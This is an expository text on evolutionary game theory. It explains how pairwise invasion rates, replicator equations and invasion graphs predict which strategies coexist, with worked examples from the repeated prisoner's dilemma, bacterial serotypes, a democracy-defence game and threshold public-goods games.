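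Pairs that coexist, like the hawks and doves of Game 1, require much rarer mutations. When either strategy becomes rare, selection brings it back, so only a long run of bad luck can eliminate it, and the expected wait grows exponentially with population size. Wu and colleagues showed that the mutation rate must be below a bound of order e^(−N)/√N, although the exact exponent depends on the payoffs and on β. Suppose that two strategies invade each other at rate 1 in a population of 100, with β = 1. According to their formulas, the population would be uniform 95% of the time only if mutations occurred in no more than about one in 10¹⁴ updates, which is too rare for any experiment.

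The difficulty disappears if selection is weak enough. If β falls in proportion to 1/N as the population grows, chance can break up a mixture fairly quickly, and the milder bound of order 1/(N ln N) applies to all games between two strategies. For more than two strategies, Wu and colleagues only speculate that this bound holds, provided no stable mixture exists among any of the strategies.

In Game 4, the chain's prediction is far from what an observer would see. Each pair is symmetric, so either strategy has the same chance of taking over from the other. With equal mutation rates, the chain predicts that each of the three strategies will have the population to itself a third of the time. Under the replicator equation, strategy 3 dies out and the other two share the population equally. Each prediction is correct in its own limit. But in a population of 100 with β = 1, strategies 1 and 2 coexist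 for so long that the chain's prediction holds only at mutation rates below 10⁻⁴⁵. At any realistic rate, an observer would nearly always find a mixture of strategies 1 and 2.

A natural repair is to add such mixtures to the chain as separate states. For Game 4, the analyst would add the even mixture of strategies 1 and 2, then estimate how often chance breaks it up and how often a newcomer takes over from it. The second estimate needs more than the pairwise fixation probabilities. Wang and colleagues calculated a single mutant's chance of taking over populations with various proportions of two resident strategies. This chance was sometimes highest or lowest at an intermediate mixture, so an average of the two pairwise values could be badly wrong. For 50 individuals, the calculation involves 1,176 simultaneous equations, one for each composition that contains all three strategies.

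With only three strategies, a computer can also solve the full process at any mutation rate. *Stability and robustness analysis of cooperation cycles driven by destructive agents* (2012) does so for a loop of cooperators, defectors and individuals who harm others. If mutations are frequent, fixation is no longer a useful idea, and *Strategy abundance in evolutionary many-player games with multiple strategies* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2011) calculates each strategy's average share of the population instead. Unlike the time shares in the chain, that average can describe strategies that are present together.

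### When a neutral newcomer opens the way for another

A strategy that cannot invade directly may still succeed through an indirect invasion. A neutral mutant, which earns exactly what the residents earn, first spreads by chance. The strategy then invades because it does well against the neutral mutant.

García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrate this with three strategies for a game in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. In their simulations, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the cooperator nothing. After each round, the game continues with probability 0.75. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The other two strategies always cooperate or always defect. Their average payoffs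 per round, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily because later ones may never take place, are:

| Game 7: payoff to | against tit-for-tat | against always cooperate | against always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| always cooperate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| always defect | 1.75 | 4 | 1 |

A defector earns only 1.75 in a population of tit-for-tat players, who earn 3, so it cannot invade. Unconditional cooperators also earn 3 there, so their share can drift up or down. Once they exceed 5/9 of the population, a defector earns more than 3 and can spread.

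The pairwise chain can include this route. In a Fermi process with 100 individuals and β = 1, a single defector has a chance below 10⁻²³ of taking over a population of tit-for-tat players, while a single unconditional cooperator has the neutral chance of 0.01. A defector then has a 0.64 chance of taking over from unconditional cooperators, and a tit-for-tat player has a chance of about 0.005 of taking over from defectors. With equal mutation rates, the population plays tit-for-tat 33% of the time, unconditional cooperation 0.5% and defection 66.5%.

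If the analyst leaves out unconditional cooperation, the same calculation predicts that the population plays tit-for-tat, and therefore cooperates, almost all the time. Including it raises defection to two-thirds of the time, even though unconditional cooperators make up the whole population only 1/200 of the time. Rules based only on which strategy wins each pair could easily overlook unconditional cooperation, because neither it nor tit-for-tat beats the other.

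In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an analyst can never be sure that the list of strategies is complete. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) proves that if the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium has some neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. A strategy may therefore look secure only because a short list leaves out the right neutral mutant.

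García and van Veelen tested how much these routes matter by simulating strategies as machines that could gain or lose internal states by mutation, with no limit on their size. To distinguish real transitions from mutants that constantly appeared and failed, they classified each population by the fewest strategies needed to account for 90% of its members. They then checked whether each departure from an equilibrium began with neutral mutants and ended with an advantageous one. Indirect invasions made up more than 80% of the transitions in populations of over 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000. In large populations, selection almost always eliminates harmful mutants, but neutral ones can still drift.

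These percentages do not mean that a pairwise chain would have captured 80% of the transitions, because the chain includes an indirect invasion only if the neutral strategy takes over completely before the next mutant arrives. Some of the simulations that García and van Veelen display had 512 individuals, each with a mutation probability of 1 in 10,000 per generation. In such a population, a neutral strategy that drifts to fixation takes roughly a thousand generations, and about fifty other mutants appear in the meantime. In Game 7, a defector could arrive when unconditional cooperators made up only 60% of the population and take over, a path that the chain leaves out.

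Defectors that arrive earlier can also protect cooperation, so the chain does not necessarily underestimate the danger to it. Defectors exploit tit-for-tat players only in the first round but unconditional cooperators in every round. Even a few defectors therefore give tit-for-tat an advantage over unconditional cooperators, which counters the drift that would let defection in.

The problem of coexistence also arises when a population returns from defection to cooperation. In García and van Veelen's example, a population of defectors first drifts towards suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds before it starts copying can then invade. With the payoffs used above, this newcomer earns 2.25 against suspicious tit-for-tat, which earns 1 against itself. But suspicious tit-for-tat earns 3.25 against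 the newcomer, which earns 3 against itself, so each can invade the other. They settle at a mixture in which the newcomer has a share of 5/6, and in a large population the chain would need this mixture as an extra state.

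## Predicting mixtures from the sizes of pairwise invasion rates

To add mixtures to the chain of takeovers, we need to know which mixtures last. Fixation probabilities alone do not show this, but in a very large population the sizes of the pairwise invasion rates do. If the population is also well mixed and individuals interact two at a time, these rates determine the whole replicator equation. An analyst who has measured every rate can then calculate all the equilibria and their stability without testing three strategies together.

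### Why the rates describe the whole game

Invasion rates can replace payoffs because adding a constant cⱼ to every entry in column j raises each strategy's average payoff by cⱼxⱼ, and the population average f̄ by the same amount. The differences fᵢ − f̄, which set the growth rates, do not change. Choosing cⱼ = −pⱼⱼ turns each payoff pᵢⱼ into the invasion rate aᵢⱼ and puts zeros on the diagonal. In Game 1, this means adding 2 to the first column and subtracting 1 from the second. The hawk's row becomes (0, 1) and the dove's row becomes (2, 0). The replicator equation is then

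dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ − Σⱼₖ aⱼₖxⱼxₖ)

The shift discards information about the population's average payoff. In Game 7, tit-for-tat players earn 3 from one another and defectors earn 1, but the shift sets both diagonal entries to zero. It doesn't affect how the shares change. The derivation requires payoffs to be weighted averages of pairwise payoffs, which generally fails when individuals interact in groups of three or more.

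Madec and Gjini (2020), in *Predicting N-Strain Coexistence from Co-colonization Interactions*, arrived at the same equation from a model of infection. Their hosts carry no strain, one strain or two, and carrying strain i changes a host's susceptibility to strain j. With ten strains, the model has 111 kinds of host. If the strains are nearly alike, however, the total numbers of uncolonised, singly colonised and doubly colonised hosts settle quickly. The strains' shares then change slowly, according to

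dxᵢ/dτ = Θxᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ − Σⱼₖ aⱼₖxⱼxₖ)

Here τ is slow time and Θ is a positive constant that sets the speed of change. Madec and Gjini write λᵢʲ for aᵢⱼ and call it pairwise invasion fitness. They conclude that the pairwise rates are enough to reconstruct the dynamics of all the strains together. *Multi-strain SIS dynamics with coinfection under host population structure* (2026) extends the derivation to structured host populations, again for nearly identical strains.

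### Solving for the mixture

In a lasting equilibrium with all n strategies, each must earn the same. This gives n − 1 equations, and the requirement that the shares add up to one gives another. All n equations are linear, so if two different mixtures satisfied them, every mixture on the straight line between the two would as well. There can therefore be at most one isolated equilibrium with all strategies present. In exceptional cases there are infinitely many equilibria, as in Game 7, where every mixture of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation is an equilibrium.

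For three strategies, *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* gives the solution explicitly. The shares are proportional to

n₁ = a₁₂a₂₃ + a₁₃a₃₂ − a₂₃a₃₂

n₂ = a₂₁a₁₃ + a₂₃a₃₁ − a₁₃a₃₁

n₃ = a₃₁a₁₂ + a₃₂a₂₁ − a₁₂a₂₁

If the three numbers have the same sign, dividing each by their sum gives the equilibrium shares. Otherwise, no equilibrium contains all three strategies. In Game 5, the numbers are 4, 1 and 3, so the shares are 1/2, 1/8 and 3/8, as found earlier.

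### Testing whether the mixture is stable

An equilibrium is of little use for prediction if small disturbances grow. Near an equilibrium with shares xᵢ, a small deviation dⱼ in the share of strategy j changes the share of strategy i at the rate Jᵢⱼdⱼ, where

Jᵢⱼ = xᵢ(aᵢⱼ − Σₖ xₖaₖⱼ)

Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the rate at which a particular combination of deviations grows or shrinks. One eigenvalue is always zero because the shares must add up to one, and it can be ignored. If all the others have negative real parts, the population returns to equilibrium after a small disturbance.

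The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries. Since the invasion-rate matrix has zeros on its diagonal, that sum is −f̄, where f̄ is the average payoff calculated from the invasion rates. A mixture that recovers in this way must therefore have a positive f̄. An outsider can invade only if its average invasion rate exceeds f̄, so every such mixture resists invasion to some degree.

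With three strategies, only two eigenvalues matter. Both have negative real parts if n₁, n₂ and n₃ are all positive and

P = a₁₂a₂₃a₃₁ + a₂₁a₁₃a₃₂

is positive too. P has the same sign as f̄ here, because f̄ = P/(n₁ + n₂ + n₃). Four numbers are therefore enough to test any three-strategy mixture:

| | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | P | Three-strategy equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | stable |
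| Game 3 | −2 | 3 | 1 | 11 | none |
| Game 4 | 4 | 4 | −8 | 8 | none |
| Game 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 | stable |
| Game 6 | 3 | 2.7 | 1.35 | −6.75 | unstable |

The test distinguishes Game 2 from Game 3, which has identical pair outcomes, but it applies only to populations near the equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that a permanent three-strategy game must have positive P and f̄, but Game 2 meets both conditions and is not permanent.

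### When a loop of wins leads to coexistence

Winners alone say least about the outcome when they form a loop. In the next game, a and b are positive numbers.

| Game 8: invasion rate of | into 1 | into 2 | into 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| strategy 1 | 0 | −a | b |
| strategy 2 | b | 0 | −a |
| strategy 3 | −a | b | 0 |

Strategy 2 excludes strategy 1, strategy 3 excludes strategy 2, and strategy 1 excludes strategy 3, whatever the values of a and b. The only equilibrium with all three strategies has equal shares. Each strategy's payoff there is (b − a)/3, so the equilibrium is stable if b is larger than a.

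The product of the shares, V = x₁x₂x₃, shows what happens far from equilibrium. V is largest when the shares are equal and zero when any strategy is missing. The replicator equation gives

d(ln V)/dt = ½(b − a)[(x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + (x₃ − x₁)²]

The term in square brackets is positive unless all the shares are equal. If b exceeds a, V keeps rising and the population spirals in to equal shares from any starting point where all three strategies are present. If a and b are equal, V never changes and the population follows a closed loop set by its starting point. If a exceeds b, V falls towards zero and the cycles widen.

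The rates also determine how fast the cycles widen. While strategy 1 holds nearly the whole population for a time T, strategy 3 shrinks by a factor of about e^(−aT). It then recovers at rate b while strategy 2 is dominant, which takes time aT/b. Each period of dominance is therefore about a/b times as long as the one before. With a = 1.25 and b = 0.75, a period of 4 time units reduces the shrinking strategy to less than 1% of the population. Two periods later, the strategy that is shrinking falls to about one in a million. The time-averaged shares never settle, because each new period of dominance is long enough to shift them.

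When the rates around a loop differ, their products determine whether the three strategies coexist. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* proves that they do if the product of the three winning rates exceeds the product of the sizes of the three losing rates. Comparing averages instead can give the wrong prediction. For example, winning rates of 4, 1 and 1 have a mean of 2, which is larger than losing rates of size 1.7 each, but the products are 4 and about 4.9, so coexistence fails.

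The threshold is hard to locate by observation. If b = 1.02 and a = 0.98, a cycle near the equilibrium takes about 11 time units, and a disturbance needs about 14 cycles to shrink to 37% of its original size. If the two values are swapped, disturbances grow at the same slow rate. An experiment lasting a few cycles could easily be too short to distinguish lasting coexistence from eventual extinction.

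Such loops may be uncommon among strategies that evolved from one another. In *Why is cyclic dominance so rare?*, Park, Pichugin and Traulsen (2020) simulated populations in which each mutant inherited its parent's payoffs with some random variation. Among trios in which every pair ended in exclusion, only about 3% formed loops, compared with 25% if the winners had been random. In a loop, every column of the invasion-rate matrix has one positive and one negative rate, while in a hierarchy of three only one column does. Closely related types tend to do similarly well against the same opponent, so opposite signs in a column are less likely.

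### The same pairwise rates with a different outcome

The threshold at a = b also depends on payoffs that change in proportion to the shares. Kuperman (2026), in *Mate-finding Allee and crowding terms in replicator dynamics*, added a term to each strategy's growth rate to represent two effects: rare types struggle to find mates, and common types crowd themselves. With h measuring how hard it is to find a mate, the term is

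x(1 − x)/(x + h)

This is zero when a strategy is absent or makes up the whole population, so it leaves every pairwise invasion rate unchanged. In a mixture, it is positive for every resident and can change the outcome.

In one of Kuperman's examples, defectors always earn c more from the game than cooperators. The pairwise rates are c for defectors and −c for cooperators, so the usual replicator equation predicts that cooperation will disappear. With h = 0.1 and c below 0.376, however, a stable mixture with a minority of cooperators also exists. Cooperators still cannot invade when rare, but they persist if they start common enough.

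The same term can stabilise a loop that would otherwise be unstable. For Game 8 with a = 1.25, b = 0.75 and h = 0.1, Kuperman's formulas imply that populations near equal shares return to them, while populations near the edge still go through widening cycles. Two populations can therefore have identical invasion-rate matrices but develop differently. Before relying on the matrix, an analyst needs evidence that growth rates vary linearly with the shares, which cannot come from observing rare strategies invade pure populations.

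### Many strategies

With more strategies, pair outcomes can be even less informative than in trios. *Understanding the invader-driven replicator dynamics* (Le, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which strategy i invades every other strategy at the same rate vᵢ. If all the rates are positive, every pair coexists, but the strategies with the lowest rates may still die out.

To find the survivors, rank the strategies from the highest rate to the lowest. A resident with share xᵢ earns vᵢ(1 − xᵢ), since it earns nothing against its own kind. If the top k strategies coexist, these payoffs must all equal some value Qₖ, and the shares must add up to one. Hence

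Qₖ = (k − 1)/(1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₖ)

The next strategy can join only if its rate exceeds Qₖ. Suppose the rates are 4, 3, 2 and 1. The first two strategies have Q₂ = 12/7, so the third, with rate 2, joins. The first three have Q₃ = 24/13, so the fourth, with rate 1, does not, although all six pairs would coexist on their own. The final shares of the first three are 7/13, 5/13 and 1/13. Le and colleagues prove that the population reaches this mixture from any starting point with all the strategies present.

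When the rates are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, about √(2N) of N strategies survive on average, or about 20 out of 200.

The opposite surprise occurs in zero-sum games, where aᵢⱼ = −aⱼᵢ and every pair with a nonzero rate ends in exclusion. *Lecture 7 Game theory and replicator dynamics* derives such a game from a forest in which two seeds compete for each gap left by a dead tree. If the chance that one species beats another is random, the probability that exactly k of n species persist is

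C(n, k)/2ⁿ⁻¹ for odd k

and zero for even k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k species from n. With ten species, the average number of survivors is five. For comparison, the √(2N) formula gives four or five survivors from ten strategies whose pairs all coexist. Two communities can therefore keep about the same number of strategies, even if every pair coexists in one and no pair coexists in the other.

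The two kinds of coexistence differ in robustness. The invader-driven mixtures settle at fixed shares, while three or more survivors of a zero-sum game usually cycle indefinitely, as in Game 8 with a = b. Madec and Gjini point out that these neutral cycles disappear if the rates are even slightly off zero-sum. The population may then settle at fixed shares, enter a repeating or chaotic cycle, or come close to losing one strategy after another.

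For most large matrices, no short formula gives the final state, and the analyst must solve the equation numerically from the starting shares. In the easier case of symmetric rates (aᵢⱼ = aⱼᵢ), the average f̄ rises until the population reaches equilibrium, so the community becomes harder for an average outsider to invade.

### How accurately must the rates be measured?

In Game 5, strategy 2 survives only because it invades strategy 3 at a high enough rate. If that rate is r instead of 3 and the others stay the same, the three-strategy equilibrium has shares

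x₁ = 1/2, x₂ = (r − 2)/(2r + 2), x₃ = 3/(2r + 2)

Strategy 2's share falls from 12.5% at r = 3 to about 7% at r = 2.5 and reaches zero at r = 2. Below r = 2, strategy 2 dies out, even though all the pair outcomes stay the same as long as r is positive.

Suppose an experiment estimates r as 2.2, with a standard error of 0.3. The true rate is almost certainly positive, because the estimate is more than seven standard errors above zero. But if errors are normally distributed and nothing else is known about r, there is about a one in four chance that the true rate is below 2 and strategy 2 will die out.

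Errors in several rates can also combine. With r = 3, an error in r alone would have to exceed a third to remove strategy 2. Errors of 14% are enough if they affect four rates at once, with strategy 2 doing worse against both rivals than the analyst believes, strategy 1 doing better against strategy 3, and strategy 3 doing worse against strategy 1.

An error that multiplies a whole column of the matrix by a positive number is less harmful. *Spatial Evolutionary Games with small selection coefficients* shows that it changes the equilibrium shares and the speed of change, but not which strategies survive. In Game 5, doubling both rates of invasion into strategy 3 changes the shares to 8/13, 2/13 and 3/13, but all three strategies still persist. To predict survivors, an analyst therefore needs accurate comparisons between invaders of the same resident. Testing all of a resident's invaders under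 the same conditions helps, because any distortion that multiplies all their rates equally cancels out.

A matrix measured in one place may not apply elsewhere. In Madec and Gjini's model, the invasion rate is

aᵢⱼ = αⱼᵢ − αⱼⱼ + μ(αⱼᵢ − αᵢⱼ)

where αⱼᵢ measures how much carrying strain j raises a host's susceptibility to strain i, relative to a common baseline, and μ is the ratio of singly to doubly colonised hosts. Suppose that α₂₁ = 0.3, α₁₂ = 0.25 and α₁₁ = α₂₂ = 0. Strain 1 invades strain 2 at the rate 0.3 + 0.05μ, and strain 2 invades strain 1 at the rate 0.25 − 0.05μ. The strains coexist if μ is below 5, but strain 1 excludes strain 2 if μ is higher.

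Real populations span that range. In *Inference of Pairwise Interactions from Strain Frequency Data Across Settings*, Le, Madec and Gjini (2025) used values of μ from 0.93 in Iran to 16.8 in Mozambique for *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, a bacterium that many children carry in the nose and throat. They tried to infer the invasion rates from the shares of 92 serotypes (variants with different outer capsules) in surveys from five countries.

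They fitted the countries one after another, in two orders. The first began with the country that had the fewest serotypes. The second began with Nepal and required all 69 serotypes found there to form a stable mixture. Both fits reproduced the observed shares with an average error below 1% but implied almost opposite interactions. In the first fit, 88% of pairs in Nepal ended in exclusion and 6% in coexistence, while in the second, none ended in exclusion and 99% ended in coexistence. The first fit predicted lasting oscillations in three of the five countries, and the second predicted stable mixtures in all five.

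This disagreement is unsurprising because the data could do little to constrain the fits. The surveys supplied 203 serotype shares, from which the researchers estimated about 6,200 interaction coefficients, or 73% of the full matrix. The second fit had the smaller error, but it assumed the stability it then predicted. Many matrices can produce the same shares at a single moment, so a survey of an existing mixture is a poor substitute for watching strategies grow or decline when rare. Doing that for 92 serotypes would mean measuring 8,372 separate rates.

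## Testing invaders against mixtures instead of single strategies

Calculating mixtures from pairwise invasion rates works only if growth rates change linearly with the shares. An analyst who doubts that they do can test mixtures directly by letting some of the strategies settle, adding a few users of a missing one, and seeing whether they spread. A more basic reason for this test is that a strategy close to extinction has to recover among the remaining strategies, which may well be a mixture. In Game 5, for example, strategy 2 cannot invade strategy 1 alone but can invade the mixture of strategies 1 and 3 that forms without it.

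With two strategies, both persist if each can invade the other, a condition ecologists call mutual invasibility. With more strategies, each can be tested against a mixture of all the others only if that mixture exists. In Game 5, strategy 3 can't be tested against a mixture of strategies 1 and 2, because strategy 1 excludes strategy 2. Spaak and Schreiber (2023), in *Building modern coexistence theory from the ground up*, describe mutual invasibility as poorly defined for larger communities for this kind of reason. The invasion graphs of Hofbauer and Schreiber show which mixtures to test instead.

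### Building an invasion graph

An invasion graph is a diagram of mixtures joined by arrows. For a game with a payoff matrix, an analyst can build it in three steps:

1. List every mixture that lacks at least one strategy and has an equilibrium of its own. This means solving the equal-payoff equations for each set of strategies and keeping the solutions in which all shares are positive. Single strategies count as mixtures of one, and unstable equilibria count too.
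2. Calculate the invasion rate of every missing strategy into each mixture, and note its sign.
3. Draw an arrow from mixture S to mixture T if every strategy that is only in T can invade S, and every strategy that is only in S has a negative invasion rate into T.

An arrow therefore represents a possible change in which one or more strategies enter at the same time and those that disappear cannot return. Some ecologists draw arrows only for single invaders, but Hofbauer and Schreiber warn that this may hide loops.

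The method requires every missing strategy to have a nonzero invasion rate, so it doesn't apply to Game 7, where unconditional cooperators neither grow nor shrink among tit-for-tat players. If the residents can fluctuate in more than one way, a missing strategy's rate must also have the same sign in each case. The replicator equation with a payoff matrix always meets this second condition.

These are the invasion rates for Games 4 and 5:

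| Residents | Missing strategies in Game 4 | Missing strategies in Game 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 at rate 4, 3 at rate 1 | 2 at rate −1, 3 at rate 1 |
| 2 | 1 at rate 4, 3 at rate 1 | 1 at rate 2, 3 at rate 1 |
| 3 | 1 at rate 1, 2 at rate 1 | 1 at rate 1, 2 at rate 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 at rate −1 | no equilibrium |
| 1 and 3 | 2 at rate 2 | 2 at rate 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 at rate 2 | 1 at rate 1 |

In Game 4, each single strategy has arrows to the two pairs that contain it. The pair of 1 and 3 and the pair of 2 and 3 each have an arrow to the pair of 1 and 2. Strategy 3 alone also has an arrow to that pair, because strategies 1 and 2 can enter together and drive it out. No arrow leaves the pair of 1 and 2, and strategy 3 cannot invade it.

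In Game 5, strategy 1 has one arrow, to the pair 1 and 3. Strategy 2 has arrows to strategy 1 and to the pair 2 and 3, and strategy 3 has arrows to both pairs. Neither pair has an arrow to another incomplete mixture, but the strategy missing from each pair can invade it, which leads to a population with all three.

### Reading permanence from a graph without loops

A graph has no loops if no sequence of arrows returns to its starting point. Hofbauer and Schreiber proved that, for such graphs, the full set of strategies is permanent if each mixture in the graph has at least one missing strategy that can invade it. Permanent means that every strategy's share eventually stays above a fixed positive level. When some strategies are very rare, the population can only move forwards along the arrows. Without loops, it must reach a last mixture, and if a missing strategy can invade there too, the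 population moves away from extinction. This permanence also persists under small changes in the growth rates.

If even one mixture resists invasion by every strategy missing from it, the game is not permanent, whether or not the graph has loops. Game 4 fails this test because its mixture of strategies 1 and 2 resists invasion, while Game 5 passes.

An analyst does not have to check every mixture. Hofbauer and Schreiber define a −i community as a mixture that lacks strategy i and that no other missing strategy can invade. These are the mixtures in which a population without strategy i could end up. When the graph has no loops, the game is permanent exactly when each strategy i can invade all of its −i communities. Game 5 needs three tests:

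- strategy 1 invades the pair 2 and 3 at rate 1
- strategy 2 invades the pair 1 and 3 at rate 1/2
- strategy 3 invades strategy 1 alone at rate 1

The third test replaces the impossible one against a mixture of strategies 1 and 2.

An even quicker check works if the strategies can be put in a suitable order. The first must be able to invade every mixture that lacks it, the second must be able to invade every mixture that contains the first but lacks the second, and so on. Game 5 passes this check in the order 1, 3, 2. Each added strategy then gives a larger permanent mixture.

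An invasion can reduce the number of strategies even in a permanent system. In one of Hofbauer and Schreiber's examples, with five competing species, species 1 invades a community of species 2, 3 and 4 and displaces species 3 and 4, leaving only two species. Species 5 can then invade, and species 3 and 4 can return, after which all five coexist. A second five-species example has nine −i communities, and in three of them the absent species cannot invade. That system is not permanent, and a simulation of it ended with three species.

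Invaders must also be tested against unstable mixtures. Hofbauer and Schreiber consider two bistable prey species and a predator that switches towards whichever prey is more common. Each prey species competes α times as strongly with the other as with itself, where α exceeds 1. Let R be the predator's rate of gain from a full population of one prey, divided by the predator's death rate. Each prey species can invade a community of the other prey and the predator if R exceeds α, and the predator can invade an even mixture of the two prey if R exceeds 1 + α. Permanence therefore requires R to exceed 1 + α, or 2.5 if α is 1.5. No experiment would find the prey resting at the even mixture, because the slightest imbalance grows. But if the predator could not invade that mixture, it would come arbitrarily close to extinction in some communities that started near balance.

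The same tests work when the residents never reach an equilibrium. Hofbauer and Schreiber simulated three microbes competing for a nutrient in a vessel with a periodically changing flow, and calculated long-run average growth rates numerically. When the flow varied with an amplitude of 0.3, the invasion graph implied permanence, and all three species persisted. At 0.325, species 3 could not invade species 1 and 2 together, and it disappeared in the simulation. At 0.275, species 2 failed its invasion test and disappeared. The mixture tests identified the lost species in a model with no payoff matrix, but small changes in the amplitude altered the result.

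### When the graph has a loop

In Game 8, the only mixtures with a missing strategy are the three single strategies, and the arrows run from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 back to 1. A missing strategy can invade each single strategy, whatever the values of a and b. But all three coexist only if b exceeds a, so the signs in the graph are not enough to predict coexistence.

A condition that uses the sizes of the rates can settle such cases. The game is permanent if the analyst can find positive weights pᵢ, one for each strategy, such that

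Σᵢ pᵢrᵢ(S) > 0

for every mixture S that lacks a strategy. Here rᵢ(S) is the invasion rate of strategy i into S, which is zero for residents.

The product of the strategies' shares, each raised to the power of its weight pᵢ, shows why the condition works. This product is zero when any strategy is missing, and its logarithm grows at the rate Σᵢ pᵢ(fᵢ − f̄). If a strategy stays close to extinction, the population spends nearly all its time close to mixtures with a missing strategy. If the rate is positive at all of these mixtures, the product rises in the long run and the population moves away from them.

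For Game 8, the three mixtures give

p₂b > p₃a, p₃b > p₁a and p₁b > p₂a

Multiplying the inequalities together gives b³ > a³, so suitable weights exist only if b exceeds a, in which case equal weights work. This is the same threshold found earlier from the product of the shares.

With unequal rates, the weights may have to differ. Suppose that strategy 2 invades strategy 1 at rate 4, the other two winning rates are 1, and all three losing rates are −1.5. Equal weights fail because a winning rate of 1 doesn't offset a losing rate of −1.5. Weights of 1.55, 1 and 2.4 for strategies 1, 2 and 3 succeed. The weighted winning rate then exceeds the size of the weighted losing rate against every resident, by 4 to 3.6 against strategy 1, 2.4 to 2.325 against strategy 2, and 1.55 to 1.5 against strategy 3.

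Hofbauer and Schreiber describe the problem as open for complicated networks of loops. It may rarely arise in practice. Spaak and Schreiber note that field and laboratory studies rarely find communities that cycle endlessly from one set of species to another, although theory allows it.

### Defenders, disruptors and a public that does not punish

Two recent models show what mixture tests can reveal about social behaviour. Topaz (2026), in *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game*, studies people who defend democratic institutions, people who disrupt them, and a public that tolerates disruption but penalises those who confront it. Defenders beat disruptors when only those two are present, but the public displaces defenders because it avoids the costs of defence. Topaz analyses the model for rates of any size, and the numbers below are an illustration:

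| Game 9: invasion rate of | into defenders | into the public | into disruptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| defenders | 0 | −1 | 2 |
| the public | 1 | 0 | c |
| disruptors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If c is positive, the public and disruptors can invade each other, and they settle at shares of c/(1 + c) and 1/(1 + c). The invasion graph then has no loops, and permanence depends on three tests. Two succeed whatever the value of c, because the public can invade defenders and disruptors can invade the public. That leaves the test of defenders against the mixture of the public and disruptors. In that mixture, a rare defender earns (2 − c)/(1 + c) and the residents earn c/(1 + c), so defenders invade at the rate

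(2 − 2c)/(1 + c)

This is positive only if c is below 1. At c = 1.5, the public makes up 60% of the population, and rare defenders decline at a rate of 0.4, even though they invade pure disruptors faster than the public does (at a rate of 2, compared with 1.5). At c = 0.5, defenders can enter, and the population settles at about 13% defenders, 47% public and 40% disruptors, compared with 67% disruptors without defenders.

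In Topaz's general formula, the threshold for c is

b/(1 + d/e)

where b is the rate at which defenders invade disruptors, d is the rate at which rare defenders decline among the public, and e is the rate at which disruptors invade the public. The threshold is always below b. Defenders can therefore disappear even if they do better against disruptors than the public does. Topaz proved that every population with all three behaviours reaches the three-way mixture below the threshold and loses its defenders at or above it. Exactly at the threshold the invasion rate is zero, which Hofbauer and Schreiber's theorem does not cover, and Topaz needed a separate calculation to show that defenders still vanish, only more slowly.

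If c is negative, the three behaviours form a loop. With the other rates in Game 9, the weighted-sum condition gives coexistence if c is above −2 and ever wider cycles if c is below −2. Topaz simulated one game with widening cycles in finite populations. The first strategy disappeared after a median of 28 time units in populations of 1,000 and 66 in populations of 100,000, so even large populations did not cycle for long.

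The political evidence supports parts of the model. Topaz cites survey experiments in which an undemocratic position lowered a candidate's vote share by about 12 percentage points overall, but by only about 3.5 in the most realistic contests. Other studies found that people dislike some kinds of confrontation. Nobody has shown that the same people behave in both ways, and none of the cited studies measures an invasion rate, so it is unknown which side of the threshold any real population is on.

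### Partial exploiters and unconditional cooperators

In *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, Otsubo, Kido and Mori (2026) consider groups that need enough contributions for a joint project. Partial exploiters match the average contribution of the others until it reaches half of the maximum, then give less as the others give more. About 10% of participants in experiments behave this way. Partial exploiters compete with players who always contribute fully, players who never contribute, and players who match the others at every level.

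Suppose that groups have 12 members, each starting with 1 unit, and that everyone receives 4.8 units if the average contribution exceeds half a unit. In an example that Otsubo and colleagues analyse, the members of a group of only partial exploiters settle on contributing 0.44 each, so the project fails and each is left with 0.56. If one unconditional cooperator replaces a partial exploiter, the other eleven settle on contributing 10/21 each. The group's average is then 0.52, so the project succeeds and the cooperator ends up with 4.8. Cooperators can therefore invade partial exploiters. Partial exploiters can also invade cooperators, because a single partial exploiter among eleven cooperators gives nothing and ends up with 5.8.

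With these payoffs, the two strategies balance at about 82% partial exploiters and 18% cooperators. A rare defector in this mixture gets 5.8 if its group contains at least two cooperators, which happens about 61% of the time. With only one cooperator, the average contribution stays at or below half, and with none, the partial exploiters match one another until their contributions fall to zero. The defector therefore averages at most about 4.6, compared with 4.8 for the residents, so it cannot invade. Otsubo and colleagues found that people who match the others at every level could not invade either. But partial exploiters could invade a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

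These tests assume a perfectly sharp threshold and no mutation. In simulations with a less sharp threshold and a mutation probability of 1%, groups of 12 had about 56% partial exploiters and 23% cooperators. The mixture persisted, but a fifth of the population used the other two strategies. When Otsubo and colleagues left partial exploiters out, defectors prevailed in groups of nine or more. However, partial exploiters can undermine cooperation if they start to give less before the group has reached the threshold.

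### When a successful invader does not take over

A positive invasion rate means only that a newcomer spreads at first. In the invader-driven games of Le and colleagues, each strategy invades all others at a single rate of its own. The earlier mixture of strategies with rates 4, 3 and 2 has an average payoff of 24/13, or about 1.85. A newcomer with a rate of 1.8 fails to enter this mixture. With a rate of 2.2 it joins, and all four strategies persist. A newcomer with a rate of 10 also enters, but it raises the average payoff to about 2.93, and the strategy with rate 2 dies out.

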